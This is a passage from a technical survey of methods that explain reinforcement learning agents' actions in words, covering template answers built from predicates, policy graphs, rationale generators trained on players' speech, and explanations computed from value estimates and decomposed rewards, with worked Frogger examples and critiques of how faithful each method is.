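Some of the stray moves could be random actions left over from training. If the system counts every combination in which the frog moved right at least once as a target, all four are targets and the answer is "I always move right." If it counts only combinations in which the frog always moved right, there are no targets and no answer. If it uses the most frequent choice in each combination, the answer is again "a car is in front and the right is free."

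A description can be wrong in two directions. It overstates when it covers states in which the agent did not take the action, and understates when it misses states in which the agent did. The rates are the usual false positive and false negative rates:

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{\text{non-targets that the description covers}}{\text{all non-targets}}$$

$$\text{understatement} = \frac{\text{targets that the description misses}}{\text{all targets}}$$

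For "a car is in front and the right is free", the description covers 4 + 16 = 20 of the 400 non-targets and misses 6 + 4 = 10 of the 100 targets. Shorter and longer descriptions shift the balance:

| "I move right when..." | Overstatement | Understatement |
|---|---|---|
| a car is in front | 140/400 = 35% | 4/100 = 4% |
| a car is in front and the right is free | 20/400 = 5% | 10/100 = 10% |
| a car is in front, a car is to the left and the right is free | 4/400 = 1% | 50/100 = 50% |

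A description with a low overstatement rate can still mislead a user. The middle description is true in 110 states, but the frog did not move right in 20 of them. Someone who predicts a move to the right whenever there is a car in front and a free space will be wrong 18% of the time, even though the overstatement rate is only 5%. Non-targets are usually far more common than targets, so a developer should also report how often such predictions are wrong.

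Whether overstatement or understatement is worse depends on the sentence. If a robot answers "I stop when a person is in front of me", overstatement is dangerous because the robot would sometimes keep going with a person in front of it. If it answers "I swing my arm when the light is on", understatement is dangerous because the arm would sometimes swing with the light off.

### Three controllers and an injected fault

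Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on three kinds of controller: a table of learned values for a delivery task, a neural network for CartPole, and hand-written rules for a robot that inspects parts.

In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. The text generated for it was only approximately correct, because the network receives exact positions, angles and speeds, while the predicates divide these into a few named ranges. Two states with the same description can therefore lie on opposite sides of the point where the network changes its action, as with the frog and the truck. More predicates would allow narrower ranges, but would also make the sentences longer and the minimisation slower.

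The inspection robot is the best test of accuracy because a reader can compare the generated sentences with the rules in its code. Hayes and Shah also injected a fault into this controller to show how the answers could help someone find it. In a made-up example, a robot lets a part go by without inspecting it. A worker asks why, and the robot answers, "because no part was detected." The worker can see the part on the belt, so they should check the sensor rather than the rule for when to inspect.

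The paper describes its system as helping non-experts diagnose faults, but it reports no user study. The inspection example shows that an answer can contain the information a worker needs, but not how often workers ask the right question or draw the right conclusion.

### What the answers cost

The method doesn't need a collection of human explanations or a second neural network. Its sentences are also predictable, since the developer writes every phrase.

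The developer has to do this work by hand: annotate the code, write a test and two phrases for each predicate, and start again for a new task. Writing the test for "a car is in front" is easy when the program stores the cars' positions, but not when the agent receives only pixels.

Exact minimisation also takes much more computation as the number of predicates grows. Each predicate can be true, false or absent in a clause, so n predicates allow 3ⁿ possible clauses. The frog's three predicates allow 27, while twenty would allow about 3.5 billion.

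Teams of agents reach such numbers soon, because every predicate applies to every agent. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares a direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method with a version that filters out irrelevant agents and predicates before minimising. One of its tasks is a search-and-rescue mission in which drones and ground robots rescue a victim, put out a fire and clear an obstacle. These are the times for answering a "when" question on a laptop:

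| Task | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 3 robots | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue, 4 robots | over an hour | 0.03 s |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Warehouse, 19 robots | over an hour | 3.9 s |

Filtering also changes what the answers contain. Asked when the drone rescues the victim, the unfiltered system answered that it does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue, but they were in the answer because they happened to separate targets from non-targets in the log. The answer also left out that a rescue takes both a drone and a ground robot. With filtering, the answers name the robots that have to cooperate.

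In a study with 116 participants, people answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. Many of the questions asked what a robot would do "based on the explanation", so the study mainly tested whether the text contained the needed information and whether people could find it. It did not test how people did without an explanation.

The filter relies on the developer's knowledge of the task, so it can make answers less faithful to the policy. Suppose the drone had wrongly learned to rescue victims only when a ground robot was away from the fire. The unfiltered answer would contain a clue to this habit, but the filter would delete it because a sensible policy would not use that information. A developer looking for faults should generate answers both with and without the filter where time allows.

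### Robots that don't share a clock

The multi-agent method above assumes that one joint policy controls the whole team and observes everything. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the approach to robots that each follow their own policy and observe only their own surroundings. These robots' logs often don't show which of two tasks happened first.

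The system merges the logs into a diagram in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first came before the second. If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. Suppose agents 2 and 4 finish task C together, task A always comes before it, and the order of tasks B and C is unknown. The answer to "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?" is then that task A must come first and task B may need to.

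The word "may" marks uncertainty in the logs about the order of tasks, which the earlier templates could not express, but it doesn't cover other kinds of uncertainty. "Task A must be completed" still means that A came first in the simulated runs, and the policy might manage without it. The system still uses Quine–McCluskey, so the computation required still grows exponentially. Boggess and colleagues tested it with up to 19 tasks and 9 agents, and report that the explanations significantly improved people's answers in user studies.

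### Policy graphs with labels in words

Hayes and Shah use their graph to look up answers, while later researchers show the graph itself to the user as a policy summary. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) group similar states into abstract states. They draw these as nodes without verbal labels and show the agent's expected route between them, so that a person can see what is likely to follow each decision.

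Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, add the labels. Their system, CAPS, takes up to 500 time steps from the agent's runs and sorts the states into clusters with a tree that can be cut at different heights. A low cut gives a few broad clusters, and a high one gives many narrow clusters. CAPS picks the height l that minimises

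$$\text{value error}(l) + \text{average entropy}(l) + \lambda \times \text{number of clusters}(l)$$

The value error is large when the graph's arrows give a poor estimate of future reward. Entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a cluster, and it is zero when the agent always takes the same action there. The last term penalises large graphs, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

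Users supply the predicates, as in Hayes and Shah's method, but CAPS labels a cluster with every predicate that is true in more than a set share of its states, instead of minimising a formula. If a cluster contains ten road scenes and a car is in front in nine of them, the label includes "a car is in front" at a threshold of 80%. CAPS joins phrases with "or" if they exclude each other, such as "moving left" and "moving right", and otherwise with "and" or "or" depending on how strongly they correlate.

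Liu and colleagues criticise Hayes and Shah's method for including a predicate only if it holds in every state of the group, so that one odd state can remove it. In their CartPole comparison, the method produced no label for one cluster and only "Cart is moving left" for another, where CAPS also described the pole and the cart's position. The criticism depends on how one applies the method, because a formula may join several clauses with "or". Exact descriptions of mixed states still tend to be either empty or very long, and the unfiltered multi-agent version joined up to 12 clauses this way in one answer.

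The CAPS algorithm includes as many frequent predicates in a label as it can, whether or not they affect the action. A label for the frog might read "a car is in front and a car is to the left and the right is free", although the car on the left makes no difference. Minimisation would have removed the phrase about that car. A CAPS label therefore describes the agent's situation when it acts, and some of its phrases may not be reasons for the action.

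Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to leave it. In separate groups, 163 online workers saw a picture of the car with one of three graphs or no graph. They picked the node that matched the picture, learned the correct node, and then predicted the next action.

| Explanation | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
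|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, which doesn't match these results, but CAPS has a large advantage either way. People without a graph did worse than if they had guessed among the three actions, probably because it seems obvious that the car should drive towards the goal. The other two graphs had no text labels, so the study suggests that words help people read a policy graph. It can't show whether CAPS chooses its words better than Hayes and Shah's method, because no group saw labels from that method.

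CAPS also answers "why not" questions by forcing the agent to take a different action and reporting how long the agent then needs and how likely it is to fail. Khan, Poupart and Black also fill templates automatically in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, but they look for the smallest set of statements that justifies an action.

### Adding a purpose

Users can't learn what the agent is trying to achieve from a description of conditions alone. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) and *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) therefore explain an action by the situation it helps to bring about. The developer names situations the agent might be working towards, and the system uses the graph to score how strongly the agent's behaviour in each state is committed to each of them. For the frog, this could support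 the explanation "I moved right to get round the car" if moving right usually led past it.

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the idea to driving. In one scene, a vehicle travels fast and faces forward with objects ahead, and its score for keeping its lane is 0.993 out of 1. In a later scene, it moves slowly along a lane divider. The graph's best action for changing to the right-hand lane is to accelerate and turn right, but the vehicle brakes.

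That mismatch is useful because it shows the developer where the stated purpose doesn't explain the action. The vehicle may have been pursuing something not on the developer's list, and the paper proposes adding more situations. The scores come from observed behaviour, so "the vehicle intends to keep its lane" means that vehicles in this state usually go on to do so, not that anything in the controller represents a lane as a goal.

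### Faithful to the log

All these methods describe a relation between logged states and logged actions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* points out that a policy graph assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so the approach suits many kinds of agent. For the same reason, a sentence that fits every logged state may still give the wrong cause for an action.

The *Pong* agents that relied on the opponent's paddle show how a template answer can give the wrong cause. In normal play, "the ball is high" and "the opponent's paddle is high" are true in almost the same states, so either phrase separates the states in which the agent moves up from the rest. The minimiser does not favour the real cause, and if the developer wrote a predicate only for the ball, the answer will give the ball's position as the reason.

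The answers also describe the policy in general, even when a question seems to be about one event, so, like any policy summary, they may not explain a particular move. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the multi-agent system's answers look like explanations of particular decisions but describe likely paths.

*Policy Graphs in Action* tests policy graphs by turning them into surrogate agents, which look up the current combination of predicates and take the action that the graph gives for it. If a surrogate behaves much like the original agent, the predicates capture most of what determines the agent's behaviour. If it plays badly, they leave out something important. Using this test, *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) found that predicates about the other agents were crucial for reproducing cooperation.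 A surrogate for the *Pong* agent, however, could play well with predicates for the ball alone, as long as the opponent's paddle kept following the ball.

Changing what goes into the log is a stronger check. If the developer also logs games in which the opponent stands still, the two *Pong* predicates will sometimes differ, and only one will still match the agent's moves. For the frog that always moves right from one spot, the developer would log visits to that spot with the cars removed. The frog would move right with no car in front, so the rule about cars would understate when it moves right. Adding a predicate for the spot would then allow the minimiser to produce a correct answer.

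## Training a model on human explanations

Template answers contain only phrases an engineer has written. To get more natural sentences, a developer can record people explaining their own moves and train a neural network to write similar explanations for an agent's moves. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach in *Rationalization*, using the game *Frogger*. They first called the sentences "rationalizations" and later switched to "rationales", partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses.

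The procedure has four steps:

1. People play the agent's game and say aloud why they make their moves.
2. Each utterance is paired with the player's state and action at that moment.
3. A network learns to translate a state and an action into the sentence a player said.
4. When the agent acts, the developer feeds its state and action to the network, which writes a sentence in the first person.

The agent has no role until step 4, so the method works with any agent whose states and actions a developer can write as a string of symbols.

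### Recording people as they play

Matching speech to moves is hard because a player may still be explaining one move while making the next. For *Rationalization*, 12 players on three continents filmed their games, uploaded the videos to a transcription service, and assigned their own utterances to actions, which produced 225 pairs.

For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan and colleagues built a version of the game that largely automates matching explanations to actions. After each action, the game pauses for 10 seconds, turns on the microphone and transcribes what the player says. Players can correct the text, reuse an explanation when they repeat a move, and edit their explanations during a replay at the end. The text did not need manual cleaning afterwards.

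Sixty players explained over 2,000 actions in about 36 minutes each, or 36 hours in total, which is roughly one explanation a minute. A new game needs new recordings, and Ehsan and colleagues leave open how much data a larger game would require. They also point out that pausing for explanations suits games with separate turns. A driver or a robot arm can't stop every second to explain an action.

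Because of the pause, players also explain a move after making it, when they have already seen how it turned out. Ehsan and colleagues base their approach partly on the observation that people lack full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and sometimes invent plausible ones when asked. The recordings may therefore include invented reasons. A model can still learn from them to produce sentences that sound human, but they may not accurately describe how even the players decided.

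### From a game state to a sentence

The network is an encoder-decoder, a design that researchers developed largely for translation. The encoder reads the state one symbol at a time, where a symbol might stand for a car, a log or an empty square. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. The decoder starts from this summary and writes the sentence one word at a time. At each step, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, picks a likely one, and takes that word into account when choosing the next. An attention mechanism lets the decoder give extra weight to particular input symbols as it writes.

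Networks of this kind usually learn by minimising

$$L = -\sum_k \log p(y_k \mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}, s, a)$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, and yₖ is the k-th word that the player said. The loss L is large when the network gives the player's words low probabilities. Suppose a player said, "I moved right because a car was in front of me." If the network gives "car" a probability of 0.1 after "because a", that word adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Training therefore makes the network better at predicting what a human says in a given state after a given action, but the formula has no term for how the agent chose the action.

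### Agreement with a grammar

A generated sentence can be right without matching anything a player said, which makes it hard to score. Ehsan and colleagues needed known right answers to compare against, so they used the 225 pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces sentences like the players'. Each rule applies to certain combinations of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it.

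They then used the grammar to write a sentence for every possible combination on three maps, where obstacles filled 25%, 50% or 75% of the space. They kept 20% of the examples for testing and duplicated the rest until each rule had 1,000. To discourage the network from memorising boards, they blanked out 30% of the rows in each training example.

To score a generated sentence, they used BLEU to compare it with every sentence the grammar could produce. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, with 1 for a perfect match. They then checked whether the closest sentence's rule was the one behind the test example. One baseline always used the most common rule on the map, and another picked a grammar sentence at random.

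| Share of obstacles | Network | Most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 0.777 means that the network's sentence matched the grammar's rule in 77.7% of test cases. Running the grammar itself would score 100%. The result shows that an encoder-decoder can learn when each type of sentence is appropriate, which was worth establishing before training on real speech. The scores would be the same whichever agent played the game, so they don't show that any sentence was true of an agent.

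Ehsan and colleagues discarded sentences whose best BLEU score was below 0.7, but the paper doesn't make clear whether these counted as errors. If they didn't, the reported accuracies are too high. The test examples also came from the same maps as the training examples, so the experiment didn't measure how well the network performs on a new map.

This version of the network also received the state after the action, which isn't available to the policy when it chooses. If a log drifted into reach only after the frog stepped right, the network could cite the log as the reason for the step, even though the agent couldn't have used that information.

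### Three robots that make the same moves

*Rationalization* also reports a test of whether people find such sentences satisfying. Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 adults to imagine having to stay inside a protective dome while robots fetched the food they needed to survive. Three robots crossed a redrawn *Frogger* board with identical moves. One gave sentences from the trained network, one only stated its action ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical utility values. Participants watched three successes and three failures, then ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were.

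The rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings, the action-declaring robot the most second-place rankings, and the numerical robot the most third-place rankings. All pairwise differences were significant (p = 0.0059 between the rationalizing and action-declaring robots, p < 0.001 for the other two comparisons). Neither of the other robots gave a reason in words, so the study shows that people prefer a verbal reason to none, but not that they prefer a rationale to a template answer.

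Some participants took the sentences as evidence of the robot's thinking. One wrote that they could "get into" its mind, and another praised it for showing "what it's doing and why". A third said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". The paper states that the sentences need not reflect how the robot decides, but their comments suggest that readers will assume they do unless told otherwise.

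### Two views of the same board

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained directly on the players' words. They built two generators. The focused-view generator receives a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, a size they chose because a Q-learning agent had learned to play well with a limited window. The complete-view generator receives the whole board, but each square has a 20% chance of being blanked out during training.

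For the same move right, the focused-view generator's explanation mentioned the cars to the left and in front. The complete-view generator's explanation was that the frog moved "to be more centered" and have more time to react to cars from either side. Both generators learned from the same recordings, and the move and its cause were the same, so the explanations must differ because of how the researchers set up the generators.

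In the first of two user studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales. One came from a generator, one was a random sentence from the recordings, and one was a player's sentence that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. Half the participants saw focused-view rationales and the other half saw complete-view ones. They rated each sentence on whether it inspired confidence, seemed human, justified the action and helped them understand it.

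Both generators scored significantly higher than random sentences on all four questions, and the researchers' chosen sentences scored higher still. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that random sentences are a weak baseline, since a random sentence may well mention logs when the frog is on the road.

Participants rated statements such as "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did", but the moves in this study came from human players, not a reinforcement learning agent. High ratings therefore can't show that the sentences explain a trained agent's behaviour. Using human moves may also have made the task easier for the generators, because they had learned from human play. *Rationalization* itself notes that reinforcement learning agents don't learn to play *Frogger* the way people do.

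The second study asked 65 people to choose directly between the two generators:

| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Each row adds up to 63, and the paper doesn't explain the two missing answers. The preference for the complete view was significant for all three questions (p < 0.001). Participants liked its detail and apparent foresight. One said knowing the agent's plans would let them catch mistakes before it made them. Another expected to find the faulty step in the agent's reasoning and fix it.

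A rationale can't be relied on to predict the agent's next move or to repair a fault, and the study didn't test whether people could do either. A tabular Q-learning agent stores values for its actions and has no written plan, so "I moved left so I can jump onto the next log" may be followed by a jump in some other direction. The complete-view generator, which uses the whole board, can also mention things that the agent never received. If an agent receives only a 7 by 7 window, a log at the far side of the board can't be its reason for moving.

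### Two agents, one sentence

Once training is over, the generator is a function G that takes a state and an action and returns a sentence:

$$\text{sentence} = G(s, a)$$

The policy affects the sentence only through the action it picks. The frog that responds to traffic and the frog that always moves right from the same spot take the same action in the same state, so G returns the same sentence for both, even if it is true of only one. G would also return that sentence for a frog that moved right at random.

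*Automated Rationale Generation* describes its method as translating the agent's "internal state and action data representations". Here "state" means the encoded game board, the frog's position and the number of lives left, not the policy's calculations.

More recordings would make the sentences more fluent and better suited to the scene, but they would not help distinguish the frogs. Adding the agent's Q-values to the input might not help either. The players' sentences don't depend on those values, so using them would do little to help a network predict the sentences. To make the text depend on the agent, the developer must also change the training sentences or force the network to use information from the policy.

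A rationale can still happen to be correct, since a human reason will often fit an agent that responds to the same things as a human player. The risk of an incorrect rationale is greatest when the agent has learned something no person would do. The *Pong* agents, for example, followed the opponent's paddle. Few human players would say they were doing that, so a generator trained on players' speech would almost certainly produce rationales about the ball.

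Mistakes raise a similar problem. Players mostly explain moves that seemed sensible to them. If an agent steps in front of a truck for no good reason, the generator was trained on few comparable examples and may produce a reason that would suit a better move. That reason would mislead a developer investigating the mistake.

### Fast communication or unfounded trust

Ehsan and colleagues openly accept a loss of accuracy because they want explanations that non-experts can follow and that arrive in real time. They expect human-like communication to increase satisfaction, confidence and rapport, and they recommend adding other explanation methods when someone needs a deeper or more accurate account.

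Milani and colleagues warn that plausible but invalid explanations may make people trust an agent more, and that this trust is unfounded unless the explanation is based on how the agent decides. They also argue that researchers need to check that an explanation is useful and accurate, not only ask people whether they believe it is useful.

The disagreement depends partly on what the sentences are for. Invented reasons do little harm when a game character is chatting about its moves. But *Rationalization* opens with a person working alongside a search-and-rescue robot who needs to know why it failed and may then retrain it or report a bug. That person needs the actual cause, so the objection by Milani and colleagues fully applies. *Rationalization* proposes a follow-up experiment on how inaccurate the sentences can become before people lose confidence. If people stayed confident despite large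 errors, that would be a reason to worry about the method.

### Taking the training sentences from the agent

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* that a model trained on human explanations learns to predict how humans interpret an agent instead of learning the agent's own logic. They therefore produced their training sentences without asking people to explain individual moves.

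Their agent played *Ms. Pacman*. For each frame, they computed an object saliency map like those of Iyer and colleagues. A group of people agreed on fixed rules for turning these maps into sentences about the direction Pacman moved and whether it was chasing something good or avoiding something dangerous. Thirty games produced 19,419 images with sentences for training and 2,050 for testing.

The generator takes five consecutive frames as input and writes the sentence word by word. Wang and colleagues had to design a new image encoder because standard ones could barely distinguish successive frames of the same game. Of the several types of attention they compared, adaptive attention, which selects image features separately for each word, gave the best results overall. Training one model took about eight hours on a single graphics card.

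This approach ties the text more closely to the agent than human recordings do. If the two frogs had different saliency maps, the rules could assign them different sentences, and a generator trained on each frog's sentences could learn the difference. Milani and colleagues group this work with *Rationalization* as using human-provided explanations, but that description omits the role of the saliency maps.

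The connection is still indirect because Wang and colleagues used the maps only to prepare the training sentences. The finished generator receives the screen and nothing from the agent. Its attention shows which parts of the screen influenced the words, and these may differ from the parts that influenced the move. The rules also contain people's assumptions about purpose, such as the rule that Pacman is avoiding a bright ghost.

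The generator has to work out the agent's move from the screen because it doesn't receive the action it is supposed to explain. The version with adaptive attention named the agent's direction correctly in 88.0% of training cases but only 64.3% of test cases. It identified objects correctly in 71.5% of test cases, but it found only 2.4% of the cherries, which appear rarely and move quickly.

Wang and colleagues write that the explanation for one frame, in which Pacman approaches a ghost, increases trust by revealing that Pacman's main intention is to eat a dot. They didn't check this intention by removing the dot and seeing whether Pacman still went that way. An incorrect explanation can also reassure a viewer about a risky move.

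A follow-up, *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020), adds a saliency map computed from the agent's Q-values to the generator's input. The generator can then produce different sentences for two agents that make the same move. The training sentences still come from rules, so the maps and rules limit how faithful the text can be.

### Making a generator look where the controller looks

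Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried another way of linking text to decisions in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their driving controller is a neural network that learned by imitating human drivers rather than by reinforcement learning. It predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard camera video. Its built-in attention mechanism gives each region of the image a weight, and the controller bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the regions' features.

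The explanations come from online workers who watched 6,984 videos, about 77 hours of driving. The workers imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why, for example that the car slowed down because it was about to merge onto a busy highway. They had no access to the drivers' thoughts or the controller's computations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are rationalizations by observers.

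They trained three versions of the generator, all of which received the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. One version chose for itself which regions of the image to use. Another had to use the controller's attention weights. The third had its own weights but paid a penalty when they differed from the controller's:

$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i} \left( \log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i} \right)$$

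Here αᶜ is the controller's weight on region i at time t, αʲ is the generator's weight, and λₐ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λₐ = 1 and the controller puts a weight of 0.8 on the car in front and 0.2 on everything else. If the generator uses the same weights, the penalty is 0. If it uses 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.19, and if it uses 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.83. The penalty therefore pushes the generator towards writing about the car in front.

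In one video, the controller's attention was on a vehicle ahead. The generators linked to the controller wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unlinked one wrote that the car was turning right. Kim and colleagues also compared the versions across many clips, using a score for similarity to the workers' explanations and ratings from human judges on 250 clips:

| Generator's attention | Similarity to human text (CIDEr-D) | Explanations rated correct |
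|---|---|---|
| Its own | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| The controller's | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Its own, with a penalty | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The best and worst ratings differ by nine clips out of 250, and the researchers report no significance test for them. The similarity scores differ more, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers also trained the controller in both linked versions to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. Without that change, the version with the penalty scored 64.19, only 2.2 points above the unlinked one. Concentrating attention also made the controller slightly worse at driving, raising its average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

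Both measures assess how plausible the explanations are to people. The judges rated whether a sentence was correct for the video, and the similarity score compares it with what observers wrote. Kim and colleagues say that grounding the text in the controller improves its plausibility. Testing faithfulness would require removing the car in front from the video and checking whether the controller still slowed down.

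Attention is also an imperfect link between the controller and the explanation generator. Kim and colleagues note that a region can have a high weight without affecting the controller's output, and they leave filtering out such regions to future work. Even a perfect attention map would only show the generator where to look, not whether the controller slowed down because the car ahead was slow, was close or had its brake lights on.

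The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents either. A controller trained to copy human drivers may respond to the same things they do, so an observer's explanation has a fair chance of fitting it. An agent that learns only from reward isn't trained to imitate people, so an observer's explanation is less likely to fit.

### Larger models and larger recordings

Researchers now use large language models to explain agents' actions more often than they use small translation networks trained for a single game. A large language model already writes fluent sentences, so developers no longer need thousands of recorded explanations to teach it how. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) is one example of this approach.

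Ehsan's generators always received the action, so they could write a suitable sentence for any move without anticipating what the particular agent would do. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) also changes the model's input. Its language model receives the earlier states, actions and rewards, but the prompt omits the decision to be explained, so the model cannot simply restate it. A second model scores the explanations, and the language model learns from these scores by reinforcement learning.

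Datasets of people thinking aloud have grown much larger. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected 144 successful runs, totaling 136,876 actions, from 64 people across 25 games whose rules and goals the players had to discover. The players talked continuously, so the recordings include their thoughts both before and after moves, but not a separate reason for each action. Because the dataset contains only successful runs, it is less useful for learning how people explain failure.

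Language models also reduce the work of analysing such speech. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) used them to convert nearly 5,000 spoken attempts at an arithmetic puzzle into diagrams of the steps people tried. The models agreed with human coders almost as well as the coders agreed with each other.

*Game-TARS* (2025) uses players' speech to train the agent itself. Players think aloud as they play while a program records the screen, the keyboard and mouse, and the sound. Speech recognition and a language model turn the audio into short written thoughts, which the program lines up with the players' actions. The agent learns from these recordings to write a thought before some of its actions. A developer can therefore alter a thought and see whether the action changes. This test was impossible with the *Frogger* rationales because they came after the agent's move.

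## Explaining an action by its expected outcomes

A model trained on human explanations can give the same explanation for two agents that act for different reasons. A developer can avoid this by computing the reason before putting it into words. The reason can come from the agent's values, which estimate what each action will lead to, or from a causal model, which describes how actions change the environment.

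### The fewest statements that justify an action

In 2009, Khan and colleagues explained the decisions of planners. A planner receives a complete model of its task, with the probability of every next state and the reward for reaching it, and calculates the best policy instead of learning by trial and error. The value of that policy from a starting state s₀ is a sum over all states:

$$V(s_0) = \sum_s \lambda(s)\, r(s)$$

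Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and λ(s) is the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the frog earns 10 points for each crossing and loses 10 for each collision. If moving right leads to an expected 0.7 crossings and 0.1 collisions, the move is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.0.

Each product in the sum can fill a template, such as "Moving right is likely to take you to the far side about 0.7 times." Where it is true, the template adds that no other action has a higher number. One such statement may not justify an action, because a poor action can also offer the best chance of a single good outcome. Khan and colleagues therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of statements that proves the action is the best one. Their program builds it in four steps:

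1. Calculate the product for every rewarded outcome of the recommended action.
2. Sort the products by how much the total could fall if the explanation left them out.
3. Add them to the explanation one at a time, assuming the worst possible reward for everything still left out.
4. Stop when the total exceeds the value of every other action.

Under the pessimistic assumption in step 3, nothing outside the list could reverse the ranking, so the list proves that the action is the best one. An action that isn't the best can never pass step 4.

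Khan and colleagues tried the method on two planners. One recommended courses to computer science students, using the records of 14,000 undergraduates, and its explanations needed one or two of four possible statements. The other prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. Across 382 states, its explanations never needed more than six of 19 possible statements. Explanations tended to be longer when the next-best action was almost as good, so a long explanation can indicate a close decision.

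In a study of the course planner, 37 students each rated three computed explanations, for a total of 111 ratings. In 71% of cases, they said the explanation provided extra information that helped them decide. They disagreed with 26 recommendations at first and changed their minds about nine after reading the explanation. Many wanted the system to consider their interests and career plans, which the planner's model left out. Because the proof covers only the outcomes in the model, a recommendation can be optimal in the model and still be poor advice.

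Students also kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. To answer this, Khan and colleagues extended the program to fill in the same templates for the student's choice, so that the two sets of numbers can be compared.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has no complete model of its task. It may have Q-values, but each of these merges every expected outcome into one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the outcomes separate from the start. The developer splits the reward into named types, and the agent learns a Q-value for each type c:

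$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. With two reward types, the frog's Q-values might split like this:

| Action | Progress | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 7.0 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
| stay | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| up | 8.5 | −7.0 | 1.5 |

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, the method subtracts one row from the other:

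$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Compared with going up, moving right loses 1.5 on progress and gains 6.0 on collision, so it wins by 4.5. Each difference is a reason for or against the move. With ten or more reward types, a full list would overwhelm the reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient set. They first add up the disadvantages of the chosen action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

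The minimal sufficient set is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. A program can find it by adding advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds d. In the comparison of right with up, d is 1.5, and the collision advantage of 6.0 exceeds it by itself. The sentence can therefore be "I moved right instead of going up to avoid a collision."

The same move has another correct reason if the user asks why the frog didn't stay. Compared with staying, moving right gains 4.5 on progress and loses 0.5 on collision, so the answer is "to make progress".

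Suppose the frog also earns points for catching flies, and that in another scene moving right gains 6.0 on collision and 1.0 on flies but loses 6.5 on progress. The set then needs both advantages, because 6.0 alone is less than 6.5 but their total, 7.0, is more. A second set holds the disadvantages that make every listed advantage necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the listed advantages once the smallest advantage is removed. Here it contains only progress, since 6.5 is more than 6.0. The sentence becomes "I moved right to avoid a collision and catch a fly, although going up would have made more progress."

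If the chosen action is at least as good on every reward type, both sets are empty. The developer then needs a separate template for "right was better in every respect".

These sets are usually smaller than those of Khan and colleagues. If Khan and colleagues' program left collisions out of the frog's explanation, it would have to assume that the frog is hit at every step. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead compare the advantages with the disadvantages that the agent has learned to expect.

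The words come from the reward types, which limits what the sentence can express. "To avoid a collision" gives a purpose but doesn't identify the car that threatened the frog. The frog that always moves right from one spot might also have learned a poor collision value for going up from there, whatever the traffic. Its move could then be correctly explained by "to avoid a collision" but not by "because a car was in front of me".

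### A false forecast can be the real reason

The parts of a Q-value must describe the same future to make sense together. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensure this by moving each part towards the target

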